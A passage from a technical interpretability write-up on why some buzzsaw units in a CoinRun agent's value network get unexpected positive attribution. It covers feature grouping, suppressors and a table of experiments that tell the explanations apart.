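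The sum is stable only when the features vary together in the image being explained. Suppose the coin detector has an activation of 1 but the wall detector has only 0.5, because the wall is partly out of view. The sum is then 1.5 with weights of 1 and 1, and 2.5 with weights of 3 and −1.

However, grouping can hide real opposition between features. Suppose lava in CoinRun usually came with a box that the agent could use to cross it, and the lava had a share of −0.05 and the box +0.04. The group's share would be −0.01, so a reader might conclude that this part of the image hardly mattered. But if the value function were linear, removing the box would lower the value by 0.04. Summing the shares would hide a suppressor in the same way.

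Reporting the sum of the absolute shares alongside the ordinary sum reduces this problem. For the lava and the box, the absolute sum is 0.09 and the ordinary sum is −0.01, which makes the cancellation obvious. For weights of 3 and −1, the sums are 4 and 2. But the sums can't show whether the cancellation is necessary or just happened to arise in training.

Someone who chooses groups after seeing the signs can nearly always find one with the expected total. It's better to choose them before computing any attributions, using the correlations between activations measured over many images of the agent's play. In CoinRun, natural candidates are the units that respond to the same buzzsaw, whether they belong to one channel or several.

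### Tests that separate the explanations

To find out why a sign is unexpected, we need tests for which the explanations predict different results. The table compares four explanations of a positive share on a buzzsaw unit. The fourth is that the sign comes from the start of the path, where activations are far from any in training. The table's predictions for the first two assume that the later layers are roughly linear in the units concerned.

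| Test | Undetermined split | Suppressor | Interaction | Start of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the later layers with new seeds | Sign varies, but the group's total is stable | Sign recurs | Sign recurs in similar images | Sign may vary |
| Remove the unit and retrain | Error returns to its old level | Error stays higher | Error stays higher | No clear prediction |
| Change the baseline from zero to half of each activation | Sign stays the same | Sign stays the same | Sign may change | Sign becomes negative |
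| Vary the unit slightly and hold the others fixed | Value rises with the unit | Value rises with the unit | Depends on the other features | Value falls as the unit rises |
| Retrain on levels without the correlation | Positive sign disappears | Positive sign disappears | Positive sign remains | No clear prediction |

No single test is enough to explain a sign. Testing on levels without the correlation shows whether the correlation is responsible at all, but it can't distinguish an undetermined split from a suppressor, because both depend on the correlation. Testing with new seeds can distinguish them.

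In the first test, the layers up to 2b should stay frozen so that each unit keeps its meaning. If chance gave the unit a positive sign in 48% of training runs, ten retrained networks would all give it a positive sign less than once in 1,000 attempts. Ten positive signs would be strong evidence against an arbitrary split, but not proof of a suppressor, because an influence outside the frame, magnified by collinearity, would also produce a recurring sign. In that case, removing the unit would increase the error after retraining, but perhaps by too little to notice.

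The baseline test sets each unit's baseline to half its activation, which is always lower than the activation itself. An average baseline could be higher, and that alone could reverse the sign. Using half also keeps the proportions within each pooling cell constant along the path, so the units of a cell still have matching signs.

The last test is feasible for objects, since a programmer can move coins, walls and platforms independently. It is much harder for two neighbouring buzzsaw units, which receive nearly the same pixels in any level. If the levels can't be changed, one could give more weight to the training images in which two features differ. Huang, Sun and colleagues used such reweighting in *Learning Generalizable Agents via Saliency-Guided Features Decorrelation* to reduce correlations in robot-control tasks, and their agents coped better with unfamiliar conditions. Reweighting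 requires at least some training images in which the features differ.

No published test of this kind appears to exist for the odd buzzsaw pair. Langosco and colleagues report that buzzsaws sometimes had positive attribution in their agents too. They found the signs hard to understand and considered only the size of the attributions.

They computed the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel without multiplying it by the pixel's difference from a baseline, so their observation isn't a close replication. In a map of these gradients, a positive sign on a buzzsaw means that brightening its pixels would raise the value. If the network recognizes buzzsaws partly by their dark pixels, brightening those pixels could make a buzzsaw harder to detect, and we should expect a positive sign from a network that treats buzzsaws as bad.
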